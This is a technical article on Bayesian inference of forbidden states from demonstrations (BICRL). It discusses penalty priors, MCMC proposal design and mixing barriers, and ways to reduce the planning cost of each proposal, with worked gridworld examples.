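If p is unknown, it needs a prior. Liu and colleagues describe BICRL's initial prior on the constraints and the penalty as uninformative. For the indicators, this can mean a uniform prior, but a flat density over all positive values of p would give a posterior that can't be normalised. As p grows, the likelihood of the hypothesis that only A is forbidden levels off at 0.8808, so the area under the likelihood curve is infinite.

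More data would not fix this. Under the hypothesis that nothing is forbidden, the penalty never applies, so the likelihood is the same for every value of p whatever the demonstrators did, and the area under it is also infinite.

The Metropolis rule uses only ratios, so it does not reveal the problem. If the record contains no violations, the chain accepts almost any change to p once p is above about 10, and p wanders over an ever wider range. The average value of p then depends mainly on when the run stopped.

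As printed, Papadimitriou and Brown's preference-based sampler has this problem. It accepts or rejects each proposal on the likelihood ratio alone, which amounts to a flat prior over all possible weights. When a feature's indicator is 0, its penalty weight does not affect the likelihood, so nothing in the printed steps keeps the weight in a sensible range or even negative. The effects are less visible because the algorithm returns the single best hypothesis and weights instead of averages over the run.

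A uniform prior from 0 to some upper bound can be normalised, but the bound affects the results. In the earlier example of ten trips, nine through B and one through A, a ban on A alone fits best at p ≈ 4.1, where the demonstrator would use A one time in ten. Penalties in the thousands or more fit extremely badly, and a prior with a very high bound puts nearly all its probability on them. Averaging the likelihood over the prior favours the ban on A over no prohibitions by about a million to one with a bound of 10, about 10,000 to one with a bound of 1,000, and only 10 to one with a bound of a million. This is an example of Bartlett's paradox, in which a wide prior meant to be neutral about the size of an effect counts as evidence against the effect.

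Demonstrations without violations set a rough lower limit on p but no upper limit. After a single trip through B, the averaged likelihood of the ban on A is 0.70 with a bound of 10 and 0.86 with a bound of 100, and it approaches 0.8808, the value for an absolute prohibition, as the bound increases. A high bound therefore does little harm unless the demonstrators sometimes break a rule.

An exponential prior avoids the sharp cut-off, but the user must still choose its mean. The nominal reward helps with this choice. If people take detours that lower their nominal reward by 2 to avoid a cell, the penalty is probably more than 2, and if they sometimes enter the cell anyway, it is probably not as large as 1,000.

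### Folding the constraint into the reward

A prohibition expressed as a finite penalty is part of the reward, so one could try to infer it with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues for this. Earlier methods for continuous tasks use nested searches for the cost function, the Lagrange multiplier, and the best policy given both. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the search for the multiplier is redundant if the set of candidate cost functions is a convex cone, because multiplying any candidate by a non-negative number then gives another candidate.

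Fixing the multiplier λ at 1 gives the same optimum as choosing it freely, because λ and the cost c appear only as the product λc. The optimum can't improve, since fixing λ only narrows the search, or get worse, since λc is itself a candidate cost that a search over costs alone will find.

Indicator vectors do not have this scaling property. Doubling 000000010 gives 000000020, which isn't a constraint hypothesis, so the sampler has to keep p as a separate number. But BICRL subtracts the product p × c from the reward, and these products do have the property. BICRL is therefore already a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the correction for each state is restricted to 0 or −p.

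The restriction makes the results easier to interpret, because the marginals of the indicators directly give the probability that something is a constraint. Glazier and colleagues have no indicators and learn a separate penalty for each feature of the environment. To get this probability, they need a second step that compares the penalty with the spread of the learned rewards.

Hugessen and colleagues tested their proposal on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the track. They compared it with an established method that uses a Lagrange multiplier. Over five random seeds, they measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. Plain inverse reinforcement learning did about as well as the comparison method on reward and generally better on violations. With three practical changes to stabilise training, it was significantly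 better on all four summary statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations.

This is good evidence that the multiplier isn't essential, but weaker evidence that the simpler method is better. Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that their approach is always better. They note that the two implementations trained the policy with different algorithms and that results varied a lot between runs. They also left out a Bayesian method from the same benchmark, so the experiments have little bearing on samplers like BICRL.

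The main objection to a learned penalty is that it may not keep an agent out of a forbidden state in a new environment. Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths. The shorter path goes through a state s and earns 10, the longer one avoids s and earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. A learner can explain this behaviour either by concluding that s is forbidden or by attaching a penalty of, say, 2 to s. In a new environment, the longer path earns only 7. An agent with the penalty then takes the shorter path, which earns 10 − 2 = 8, whereas an agent with the constraint still avoids s.

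Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a theoretical analysis backed by experiments. Correcting the reward requires fewer samples than inferring a constraint, but the corrected reward may fail to keep the policy safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint largely avoids this problem.

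Hugessen and colleagues claimed that their approach loses nothing in transfer. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' warning, because the two concern different ways of reusing what was learned. The warning applies to a correction that stays in the reward at its old size. Hugessen and colleagues propose to treat the learned function as a constraint in the new task and find a new multiplier for it there. In the two-path example, this would mean raising the penalty for s from 2 to more than 3, after which the agent takes the longer path.

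This remedy is limited because Hugessen and colleagues' method determines the cost function only up to a scaling factor. The factor doesn't matter if the limit is zero, but a limit of one entry in ten trips can't be enforced if a single entry might count as 1 or as 20. A neural network may also give small positive costs to safe states, and a limit of exactly zero would then forbid those as well. Indicators avoid both problems because each entry into a forbidden state counts as 1 and each entry into an allowed state counts as 0. For a new task, one can keep the sampled indicators and either choose a new p or make the prohibitions absolute.

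Even indicators may fail to transfer if the new environment has different dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes this difficulty. In safety analysis, a backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. One of the paper's examples is an off-road vehicle that has to avoid terrain that would flip it over. A tall truck has to avoid banks that a low car can cross. If the demonstrations come from truck drivers, "the bank is forbidden" and "overturning is forbidden" may explain them equally well, but only the second also applies to the car.

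## How the chain moves and where it gets stuck

A sampler that infers p together with the indicators needs one kind of move to switch prohibitions on and off and another to raise and lower the penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown published pseudocode that alternates between these moves, although their sampler learns from rankings of demonstrations and gives each feature its own penalty. The steps below adapt the pseudocode to BICRL's setting, with one indicator per state, a single penalty and the likelihood of the demonstrated actions.

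1. Choose a starting hypothesis c and a positive penalty p, and compute the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under them.
2. On most iterations, pick one of the n states at random and flip its indicator. Leave p as it is.
3. On every f-th iteration, leave c as it is and add Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to p.
4. Solve the MDP with the proposed pair (c′, p′) and compute the new log-likelihood.
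5. Accept the proposed pair with probability min(1, [P(D | c′, p′) × P(c′, p′)] / [P(D | c, p) × P(c, p)]). Otherwise keep the current pair.
6. Store the current pair, even if the chain has just rejected a proposal, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 takes nearly all the computing time, because it involves planning afresh for every proposal.

A related sampler in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which Brown co-wrote, gives an idea of typical settings for step 6. It samples reward weights from a random starting point, runs for 200,000 steps, discards the first 5,000 and keeps one in 20 of the rest, which leaves 9,750 samples. Papadimitriou and Brown's pseudocode has no storage step. They write that their algorithm returns the MAP estimate, but the pseudocode returns whatever pair the chain holds at the last iteration, which is one random draw.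 A program has to keep a record of the best pair so far to return the MAP estimate.

### How often to change the penalty, and by how much

Papadimitriou and Brown call f the sampling frequency. They set it to 4 for a moving point and a robot arm, so the chain makes three flips and then one penalty step. These tasks have only four features. On a 100-cell board with f = 4, the chain would propose a new p about 33 times for each time it proposed to flip a given cell. A larger f seems sensible for such a board, though p should still be proposed more often than any single flip because it affects every forbidden cell.

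The chain's speed also depends on the step size σ, which Papadimitriou and Brown set to 0.1 for the same two tasks, whose true penalties range from 10 to 100. A random walk with steps of 0.1 typically needs about 2,500 accepted steps to move 5 units, or 10,000 iterations if f = 4. Larger steps cover that distance faster, but the chain rejects more of them if the demonstrations restrict p to a narrow range.

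Flipping an indicator removes a penalty in a single move. Without indicators, a feature is allowed only when its weight is zero, and a Gaussian step almost never lands exactly on zero. Papadimitriou and Brown compared the two designs on the moving point, using 60 demonstrations in each of three quality groups and averaging over five runs. The sampler without indicators assigned weights to two features that carried no penalty. The sampler with indicators correctly identified the two constrained features, and its weights were close to the true ones.

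### Symmetric proposals and a positive penalty

The acceptance rule in step 5 is correct only if proposals are symmetric. Flips are symmetric because the chain moves from c to c′ and back by picking the same cell, with probability 1/n each way. Gaussian steps are symmetric because the density of a step depends only on its length. *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces* (Zanella, 2017) gives the general rule, known as Metropolis–Hastings. For asymmetric proposals, this rule multiplies the ratio by the probability of proposing the return move and divides it by the probability of proposing the outward move.

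A Gaussian step can make the penalty p negative, which turns it into a bonus, so a "forbidden" cell would attract the demonstrator. In the three-route example, forbidding only B with p = −5 gives the trip through B a likelihood of 0.952, the same as forbidding A and D with p = 5. The two match because every route passes through one of the three cells, so a bonus for B has the same effect as equal penalties for the other two. If the sampler allows both signs, these explanations fit the data equally well, and the marginals no longer measure how likely each cell is to be forbidden.

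The simplest remedy is to give negative penalties a prior probability of zero. The chain then rejects any step that takes p below zero and stores the current pair again. Another option is to reflect the step at zero, so that if it lands on −0.3, the chain proposes 0.3 instead. This proposal is still symmetric. A third option is to add the noise to log p, but this proposal is asymmetric, so the ratio in step 5 needs an extra factor of p′/p.

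Redrawing the noise until p is positive biases the samples unless one corrects for it. Near zero, the chain has fewer values to move to, so it proposes each of them more often. Without the correction, penalties close to zero get about half their proper weight.

### Two traps in the published descriptions

Papadimitriou and Brown define ℒ as a log-likelihood, but their pseudocode compares log ℒ′ with log ℒ and accepts a worse proposal with probability ℒ′/ℒ. Log-likelihoods here are negative, so taking the logarithm again fails, and a programmer would notice. The error in the ratio is easier to miss because the code still runs. In the three-route example, moving from 100 to 110 changes the log-likelihood from −0.170 to −3.349. The ratio of these numbers is 19.7, so the chain would always accept the move, when the correct probability is exp(−3.349 + 0.170) = 0.042.

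A worse hypothesis always has a more negative log-likelihood, so a chain with this error accepts every proposal and gives each cell a marginal of one half, whatever the demonstrators did. This is almost certainly a notation slip, not an experimental error, since the inferred weights came out close to the true ones. The pseudocode is correct if ℒ is the ordinary likelihood. A program using log-likelihoods should use exp(ℒ′ − ℒ), multiplied by the ratio of the priors.

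Liu and colleagues' description of BICRL can also mislead readers. They describe each run's posterior as becoming the next run's prior, which overcounts the evidence if the demonstrations stay the same. With one trip through B, the likelihood of 101 is only 1.13 times that of 100, but if a "run" means one iteration of the chain, 101 would be about 170,000 times as probable as 100 after a hundred iterations.

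They may simply mean that each proposal starts from the previous pair, as it does in a Metropolis chain, while the prior in step 5 stays the same throughout. Starting a second run from the pair where the first ended is also harmless.

### A few moves in the three-route example

The earlier three-route example shows how the chain moves, here with one trip through B, a uniform prior on the hypotheses, and p = 5. Each hypothesis is written as three digits, for A, B and D, with 1 meaning forbidden. The chain starts at 100, where only A is forbidden.

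| Current hypothesis | Proposal | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Forbid B | 0.042 |
| 100 | Forbid D | 1 |
| 100 | Allow A | 0.14 |
| 101 | Forbid B | 0.12 |
| 101 | Allow D | 0.89 |
| 101 | Allow A | 0.13 |

Suppose the chain first proposes to forbid B. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.61, which is above 0.042, so it stays at 100 and stores that hypothesis again. It next proposes to forbid D. This raises the likelihood from 0.844 to 0.952, so the chain moves to 101. On the third iteration, it proposes to allow D again and draws 0.35, which is below 0.89, so it returns to 100. The chain will go back and forth between 100 and 101 for most of the run, so the samples will reflect how little evidence the trip gives about D.

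If f = 4, the fourth iteration changes the penalty. Suppose the chain proposes p = 6. The likelihood rises from 0.844 to 0.867, so the chain would always accept under a flat prior. An exponential prior with mean 5 gives the smaller penalty 1.22 times the density, so the acceptance probability becomes 0.84.

The penalty also affects later flips. At p = 20, the probability of accepting the ban on B from 100 falls from 0.042 to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The chain isn't stuck, though. The hypothesis 110 is so improbable at p = 20 that a correct sampler should hardly ever visit it, and the chain still moves freely among the more probable hypotheses. It can even reach 111, which also forbids B, by forbidding D first, after which it accepts the ban on B 12% of the time.

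### Two explanations for one detour

A chain gets stuck when it can reach a second good hypothesis only by passing through bad ones. For example, a shortcut of cost 2 runs through two cells, x and y, but the demonstrator takes a detour of cost 6. Forbidding either cell would explain the detour, and the behaviour can't show which one is forbidden. Each cell has a prior probability of 0.05 of being forbidden, and p is still 5.

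The demonstrator takes the detour 1.8% of the time if neither cell is forbidden, 73% if one is, and 99.8% if both are. Combining these likelihoods with the prior gives the following posteriors.

| Hypothesis | After one detour | After three detours |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| Only x | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Only y | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A single flip can't turn "only x" into "only y", so the chain has to pass through "neither" or "both". After one detour, it accepts a move from "only x" to "neither" 47% of the time and to "both" 7% of the time, so it crosses easily. After three detours, the acceptance rate for "neither" falls to 0.03%. The rate for "both" rises to 13%, because one penalty of 5 only just outweighs the shortcut's advantage of 4 and a second ban improves the fit.

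On a 100-cell board, the chain needs an average of about 470 flip proposals to get from "only x" to "only y" with one detour as evidence, and about 1,600 with three. Most of these proposals are for cells other than x and y. The extra evidence makes the crossing about three times slower, which is inconvenient but manageable.

The chain would cross between "only x" and "only y" far less often if it could not pass through "both". Suppose the prior allows at most one of the two cells to be forbidden. After three detours, crossing through "neither" takes about 700,000 proposals. A shorter run that started at "only x" would probably give x a marginal of 1 and y a marginal of 0, when both should be about one half. If the model also assumes that the demonstrator never errs, "neither" has probability zero and the chain never crosses. *LSB* (2021), which presents a sampler for discrete problems in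 general, acknowledges that when variables depend on one another deterministically, a chain that changes one variable at a time may have to cross a region of zero probability.

The chain faces longer barriers when an explanation involves several cells. Suppose a passage five cells wide could be blocked at either of two rows, and the row between them is clearly allowed because other demonstrators have walked along it. Ten trips have taken a long way round. If the chain starts with one of the two rows forbidden, opening even one gap in that row makes these trips very improbable, so the chain has to forbid all five cells of the other row before it can allow any in the first. With a prior of 0.05 per cell and a large p, the hypothesis that forbids all ten cells is 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, times less probable than the starting one.

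### Swaps and blocks

The obvious fix for the two-cell problem is to move the prohibition from x to y in one step. Statisticians make the same kind of move in variable selection, where they decide which of many candidate variables belong in a regression. Each candidate has a 0/1 indicator, as each cell does here. The sampler in *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (2015) flips one indicator on half of its iterations. On the other half, it picks one indicator that is 1 and one that is 0 and swaps their values.

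With k forbidden cells out of n, there are k × (n − k) possible swaps. A swap leaves k unchanged, so the chain is equally likely to propose the reverse swap, which makes swaps symmetric. "Only x" and "only y" have the same posterior probability, so the chain always accepts a proposed swap between them. If x is the only forbidden cell on a 100-cell board, the chain proposes the swap to y about once in 200 iterations, compared with the 1,600 flips it takes to cross without swaps.

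This advantage disappears if many cells are forbidden. With ten forbidden cells, there are 900 possible swaps, and the chain proposes the right one only once in 1,800 iterations. On a map, it makes more sense to swap neighbours. A 10-by-10 board has 180 pairs of adjacent cells. If x and y are neighbours, a sampler that picks one of these pairs at random and exchanges the two indicators will propose the right swap once in 360 iterations, however many cells are forbidden. If x and y are further apart on the same shortcut, the sampler would need several such swaps, each of which leaves one cell of the shortcut forbidden.

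Swapping single cells doesn't help with the five-cell row, because the first swap opens a gap. The row needs a block move, which changes many indicators together. Flipping ten cells chosen at random would almost never work, since a 100-cell board has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Exchanging the contents of two whole rows would work, and that move is symmetric if the sampler picks the rows without regard to the current hypothesis. But a user would have to guess that prohibitions come in rows. Blocks shaped like walls or rectangles seem reasonable for a building, but less so for the adventure games with keys and doors, where neighbouring states needn't share a prohibition.

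*Optimal Scaling for Locally Balanced Proposals in Discrete Spaces* (2022) derives the best step size, here the size of a block, for both random flips and proposals that use information about the posterior. It notes that an earlier analysis by Roberts (1998) assumed independent and identically distributed indicators. Indicators on a shared shortcut are far from independent, so any general rule for block size is a starting point for tuning.

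A related method, Hierarchical BICRL by Papadimitriou and colleagues, infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines the results. This makes each inference smaller but doesn't add a new kind of move, so a chain within one part can still get stuck between x and y.

### Tempering

Tempering makes bad hypotheses less bad for a while. In parallel tempering, several chains run at once, and each raises the likelihood to its own power β between 0 and 1. The chain with β = 1 samples the true posterior. A chain with a low β treats the demonstrations as weaker evidence and moves more freely. From time to time, two chains propose to exchange their hypotheses. If they have powers β₁ and β₂ and current likelihoods L₁ and L₂, they accept with probability

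min(1, (L₂ / L₁)^(β₁ − β₂)).

Only samples from the chain with β = 1 count towards the marginals. (The power β has nothing to do with the demonstrator's softmax temperature, which stays fixed.)

In the two-cell example, three detours at β = 1/3 have exactly the same weight as one detour at β = 1, so the β = 1/3 chain accepts the move from "only x" to "neither" 47% of the time. It soon reaches "only y" and can pass that state to the main chain. The drawback is that each extra chain has to solve its own MDP at every step.

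Tempering the likelihood alone would not free the chain from the five-cell row, because that barrier comes from the prior. The prior makes each additional prohibition 19 times less probable, and the chain with β = 1/3 uses the same prior. The prior would have to be tempered too, but the tempered chains would then spend much of their time forbidding cells all over the board, and more intermediate values of β would be needed to connect them to the main chain.

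### Informed proposals

In the moves described so far, the sampler chooses a cell without regard to how plausible the result is. For continuous unknowns, a sampler can use the slope of the log-posterior to guide its proposals. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of PolicyWalk that does this for rewards, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This doesn't work directly for a 0/1 indicator, which has no slope. Zanella mentions attempts to replace discrete variables with continuous ones, but warns that this can produce an irregular distribution with many peaks, which is hard to explore.

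Zanella's alternative scores all the neighbours of the current hypothesis c before choosing one. For single flips, the neighbours are the n hypotheses that differ from c in one cell. The sampler proposes each neighbour with probability proportional to g(t), where g is some function and t is the neighbour's posterior probability divided by that of c.

The obvious choice is g(t) = t, which favours each neighbour in proportion to its probability, but this overdoes it. Zanella shows that when moves are small, such proposals by themselves lead towards a distribution proportional to the square of the target. Two hypotheses with odds of 3 to 1 would appear with odds of about 9 to 1, and the accept/reject step would have to undo the excess. He recommends functions that satisfy

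g(t) = t × g(1/t),

such as the square root of t. He calls these locally balanced. For them, the acceptance probability simplifies to min(1, Z(c) / Z(c′)), where Z(c) is the sum of g(t) over the neighbours of c.

From 100 in the three-route example, the ratios are 1.128 for forbidding D, 0.139 for allowing A and 0.042 for forbidding B. Their square roots are 1.06, 0.37 and 0.20, so the informed sampler proposes these moves 65%, 23% and 12% of the time. A blind sampler would propose each a third of the time. The informed sampler accepts the ban on D with probability 0.995. When at 100, it leaves on 77% of steps, compared with 39% for the blind sampler.

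The informed chain does no better than the blind chain at the two-cell barrier. If x and y are the only cells in question and there have been three detours, each chain moves from "only x" to "both" on about 6.7% of steps. The informed chain proposes "both" nearly every time, but it rejects most of these proposals because Z is 14 times larger there than at "only x". It scores only single flips, so its scores don't cover "only y", which is two flips away.

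If the neighbourhood also includes swaps, the informed chain finds "only y" at once. The Hamming Ball sampler, which Zanella also discusses, considers every hypothesis within a chosen number of flips, using extra random variables to keep the sampling correct. On a 100-cell board, there are 5,051 hypotheses to score within two flips of any hypothesis, counting the hypothesis itself. Zanella adds that the extra variables can be strongly correlated with the chain's state, which can severely slow convergence.

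Locally balanced proposals have strong support in other fields. Zanella reports that they improve efficiency by orders of magnitude on permutations, the Ising model of magnetism and record matching between databases. For variable selection, *Adaptive random neighbourhood informed Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2021) cites theory and experiments in which they outperform blind proposals and the choice g(t) = t. Forbidden-state indicators are a natural next application, but nobody appears to have tried swaps, tempering or informed proposals on them. Papadimitriou and Brown's sampler makes only blind single flips.

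Informed proposals would help only if they save more computation than scoring the neighbours takes. *Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (Zhou, Yang, Vats et al., 2021) proved that an informed sampler that adds, deletes and swaps variables can mix fast enough to make up for the extra computation. The theorem concerns regression, where a neighbour's score comes from matrix algebra on a fixed table of data. On a 100-cell board, an informed single flip means solving about 100 MDPs per step instead of one, so it would have to cut the number of steps about a hundredfold just to match the total computation of an uninformed flip.

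## The cost of re-planning for every proposal

Planning takes up most of the sampler's time, whether it scores one neighbour of the current hypothesis or a hundred. Ramachandran and Amir called calculating the optimal values at each point of their chain "an expensive operation". Papadimitriou and Brown likewise say that most constraint-inference methods are computationally demanding because they have to optimise a new policy at each iteration.

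Rejected proposals take as much computation as accepted ones. The acceptance probability depends on the likelihood of the proposed hypothesis, so the sampler has to plan before it can accept or reject the proposal. In the three-route example, a chain at 100 rejects the ban on B 96% of the time. Each of these rejections requires solving a complete planning problem and only adds another copy of 100 to the chain.

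Nearly all flips need planning, but a few proposals do not. The sampler can immediately reject a negative penalty because its prior probability is zero, and a change to p makes no difference if the current hypothesis forbids nothing.

### Counting the multiplications

On a 10-by-10 board with four actions and a slippery floor that gives each action three possible next states, one sweep of the Bellman recursion updates every state once and takes 100 × 4 × 3 = 1,200 multiplications by transition probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.95, each sweep reduces the largest error in the values by at least 5%. Cutting the initial error to 10⁻⁴ of its size takes about 180 sweeps, because 0.95¹⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴. One proposal therefore takes about 216,000 multiplications, and 10,000 proposals take about 2.2 × 10⁹, not counting the exponentials and logarithms.

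A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would finish 10,000 proposals in a few seconds. But that is only 100 proposals per cell, and the chain in the two-cell example took about 1,600 to cross once, so a usable run may have to be many times longer.

A 20-by-20 board has four times as many states, so each sweep takes four times as much computation. Keeping to 100 proposals per cell also means four times as many proposals, so the total is 16 times higher, at about 3.5 × 10¹⁰. This total assumes that the discount factor stays at 0.95, which reduces a reward in the far corner, 38 moves away, to 14% of its value. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 to give distant goals more weight increases the number of sweeps per proposal from 180 to about 917. This growth in computation is one reason to divide a board into regions, as Papadimitriou and colleagues do in Hierarchical BICRL.

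The sampler can sometimes stop a planning run early if it draws its random number before planning, because the likelihood needed for acceptance is then known. If every action value is within e of its final value, the log-probability of each recorded action is within 2e of its own final value. Suppose there are 100 recorded actions, the initial error is 20, and the proposal's log-likelihood is 3 below the threshold. The sampler can safely reject the proposal once e is below 0.015, which takes 141 sweeps. This saves about a fifth of the work, and more if the record is short or the proposal is very poor.

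### Starting from the previous solution

Flipping one cell often changes the values only slightly, so the values from the last accepted hypothesis should be a better starting guess than zeros. Using them, called a warm start, requires no new assumptions, but the savings are limited because the error shrinks by a constant factor per sweep. With a discount factor of 0.95, a starting guess ten times closer saves 45 of the 180 sweeps, and one a hundred times closer saves 90.

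A warm start also makes a loose tolerance riskier. If the solver stops early, the computed likelihood of a hypothesis depends slightly on which hypothesis the chain came from. The Metropolis rule assumes that each hypothesis has a single likelihood, so the tolerance has to be tight enough that the difference doesn't matter.

PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler for rewards, uses a different kind of warm start. It keeps the optimal policy for the current reward and checks whether that policy is still optimal for the proposed one. This check takes little computation because, for a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards. The sampler re-plans only if the check fails, and it then runs policy iteration from the old policy. Policy iteration alternates between calculating a policy's values and switching to better actions. Ramachandran and Amir say that a few rounds are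 usually enough, because the new policy is usually only slightly different from the old one.

On the 100-cell board, the check takes about as much computation as one sweep if the sampler stores the matrix that turns rewards into values for the current policy. If the old policy passes, the check replaces 180 sweeps. A round of policy iteration takes more computation than the check because it involves solving a system of 100 linear equations, which requires about 333,000 multiplications with a general solver. Even one round can therefore take longer than planning from scratch by sweeps, unless the solver takes advantage of each cell having only a few neighbours.

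The old policy is also less likely to remain optimal when the sampler flips indicators, because a flip with p = 5 changes the reward by 5, whereas PolicyWalk's lattice steps change it very little. Suppose the floor is dry, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the policy moves right along each row and then down the last column. This policy stays optimal if a cell in the first column is forbidden, since it never enters that column from elsewhere. But if a cell in the middle of the board is forbidden, an agent to its left does better by going down first, which avoids the penalty with no extra moves.

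This check also relies on the older likelihood, which applies a softmax to optimal values. With soft values, the policy is a set of probabilities that shifts slightly whenever the reward changes, so the old policy almost never passes the check. A warm start from the previous values is then the better choice.

### Remembering hypotheses already scored

A sampler can also store the likelihood of each hypothesis and look it up if the chain proposes the same one again. This cache doesn't change the samples. It takes little memory, since a hypothesis on a 100-cell board is only 100 bits. In the three-route example, where the chain goes back and forth between 100 and 101, the cache would eliminate most of the planning if the penalty is fixed.

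The obstacle is the penalty p, because the likelihood depends on it as well as on the hypothesis. If the chain makes three flips between penalty steps and accepts most of those steps, only about one flip in a hundred on a 100-cell board would be a repeat. A user could restrict p to a short list of values, as PolicyWalk does for rewards, or change p much less often.

Even with a fixed penalty, a cache works well only if the chain keeps returning to the same few hypotheses. After 100 proposals from one hypothesis on a 100-cell board, the cache holds about 63% of that hypothesis's neighbours, and after 300 proposals it holds 95%. A chain stays at one hypothesis that long only when the demonstrations give strong evidence about nearly every cell. If the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about 60 cells and the prior is uniform, the chain accepts most flips of those cells, so it moves among 2⁶⁰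 hypotheses and almost never visits one twice.

### Scoring a flip with a stored inverse

For some tasks, the soft Bellman recursion turns into a set of linear equations. The task needs certain transitions, no discounting, and a goal that ends the trip. The recursion is then

exp(V(s)) = Σ exp(r(s, a) − p × c(s′) + V(s′)),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Define u(s) = exp(V(s) − p × c(s)), which is the exponentiated value of arriving in s, including any penalty for entering it. At the goal, u = 1. Substituting u into the recursion gives one equation for every other state:

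exp(p × c(s)) × u(s) − Σ exp(r(s, a)) × u(s′) = b(s).

The sum covers moves to states other than the goal, and b(s) is exp(r) for a move straight to the goal, or 0 if there isn't one. Together, the equations form the linear system A u = b, where A is an n-by-n matrix with one row per state.

The indicator for cell j appears only in row j, where the diagonal entry contains 1 if the cell is allowed and exp(p) if it is forbidden. A flip therefore changes one row of A, and only one number in that row. If the sampler has stored the inverse G = A⁻¹, it can use a standard result called the Sherman–Morrison formula to find the new solution:

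u_new(s) = u(s) − G(s, j) × d × u(j) / (1 + d × G(j, j)).

Here d is exp(p) − 1 when the flip forbids the cell, and 1 − exp(p) when the flip allows it. The fraction is the same for every s, so computing all n new values takes about n multiplications. The sampler updates G only if the chain accepts the proposal, using a similar formula that takes about n² multiplications.

We can check the formula on the three-route example. With no prohibitions, exp(V) at the start is exp(−2) + exp(−4) + exp(−6) = 0.1561. Now forbid A with p = 5, so d = 147.4. There is only one way from the start to A, so G(start, A) is exp(−2) = 0.1353, and both u(A) and G(A, A) are 1. The formula gives

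0.1561 − 0.1353 × 147.4 / 148.4 = 0.0217.

The probability of the trip through B is therefore 0.0183 / 0.0217 = 0.844, the same figure we obtained earlier by recomputing all three routes.

For complete trips to the goal, the likelihood depends only on the reward of each trip and the value of its starting state. The sampler therefore needs just one new value for each starting state, and the computation needed to score a flip no longer depends on the size of the board.

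The saving is smaller than a comparison with 216,000 multiplications suggests, because ordinary sweeps also take less computation in these tasks. With deterministic transitions, a sweep of the 100-cell board takes 400 multiplications. If each step carries a penalty of 2, about 40 sweeps are enough, or 16,000 multiplications per proposal. With a stored inverse, scoring a proposal takes 100 multiplications and accepting it takes another 10,000. If the chain accepts 30% of proposals, the average is 3,100, about a fifth of what sweeping requires. On a 20-by-20 board, updating the inverse takes 160,000 multiplications, more than the 115,000 or so needed to solve the task again by sweeps. The stored inverse still takes less computation on average there, but only because the chain rejects most proposals.

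The stored inverse is more useful for informed proposals, which need a score for every neighbour. Scoring all 100 single flips with it takes about 10,000 multiplications, less than one ordinary planning run. An informed sampler could then break even without cutting the number of steps a hundredfold.

A penalty step takes more computation because it changes the diagonal entry of every forbidden cell. With ten forbidden cells, accepting a new p takes about ten updates, or 100,000 multiplications. Rounding errors also build up over many updates, so a program should recompute the inverse periodically.

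*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses the same kind of linear equation to explain how the brain might replan quickly. It builds on a class of decision problems that Todorov had shown to be linearly solvable. Its stored matrix, the default representation, measures how close states are to one another under a default way of moving. The matrix stays the same when the goals change, so an agent can use it to find a new policy without planning from scratch. A new barrier adds a separate term to the matrix, much as a new prohibition does here. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations* (2025) points out that there was no efficient general way to learn this matrix gradually from experience. That matters less for a constraint sampler, which already has the transitions and can calculate the inverse directly.

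Without discounting, the soft values may be infinite. On a 10-by-10 board, the number of routes of a given length grows almost fourfold with each extra move. If the penalty per move is 1, each extra move reduces a route's weight only by a factor of 2.7, so the total weight of all routes is infinite. A program that solves the linear equations anyway will get negative numbers for some states, even though the solutions should be exponentials, which are always positive. With four actions, a penalty above log 4 ≈ 1.39 per move is enough to prevent this. Piray and Daw avoid the problem by averaging over the default moves instead of summing. If there are always four moves and the default is uniform, this is equivalent to adding 1.39 to the penalty per move.

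Discounting also prevents infinite values, but it makes the equations non-linear, because the recursion then contains exp(V(s′)) raised to the power 0.95. Random transitions, such as those on a slippery floor, have a similar effect, because the expected value inside the exponential becomes a product of powers. Anyone who needs BICRL to handle random transitions therefore can't use this shortcut.

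### Sampling values instead of rewards

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids planning by reversing the calculation. Getting from rewards to values means solving the whole planning problem, but getting from values to rewards takes a single pass of the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state).

The method, called ValueWalk, therefore runs its chain over the action values. For each proposed set of values, it calculates the rewards that would have produced them, applies the prior to those rewards, and calculates the likelihood directly from the values. A determinant corrects for the change in volume between value space and reward space. The gradient is also easy to compute, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to propose distant points that are still plausible.

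The test was a gridworld with 50 demonstrated steps. In the 3-by-3 version, the agent starts in the top-left corner, and the goal in the top-right corner has a reward of 10. The cell between them is unsafe and has a reward of −30. On this grid, the posteriors from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards. The table gives the seconds of computing time per effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent draw. The middle column shows a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but still plans at every step.

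| Board | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PolicyWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 (9 states) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 6 by 6 (36 states) | 0.71 | 4.18 | 9.00 |
| 12 by 12 (144 states) | 0.77 | 18.44 | 246.43 |

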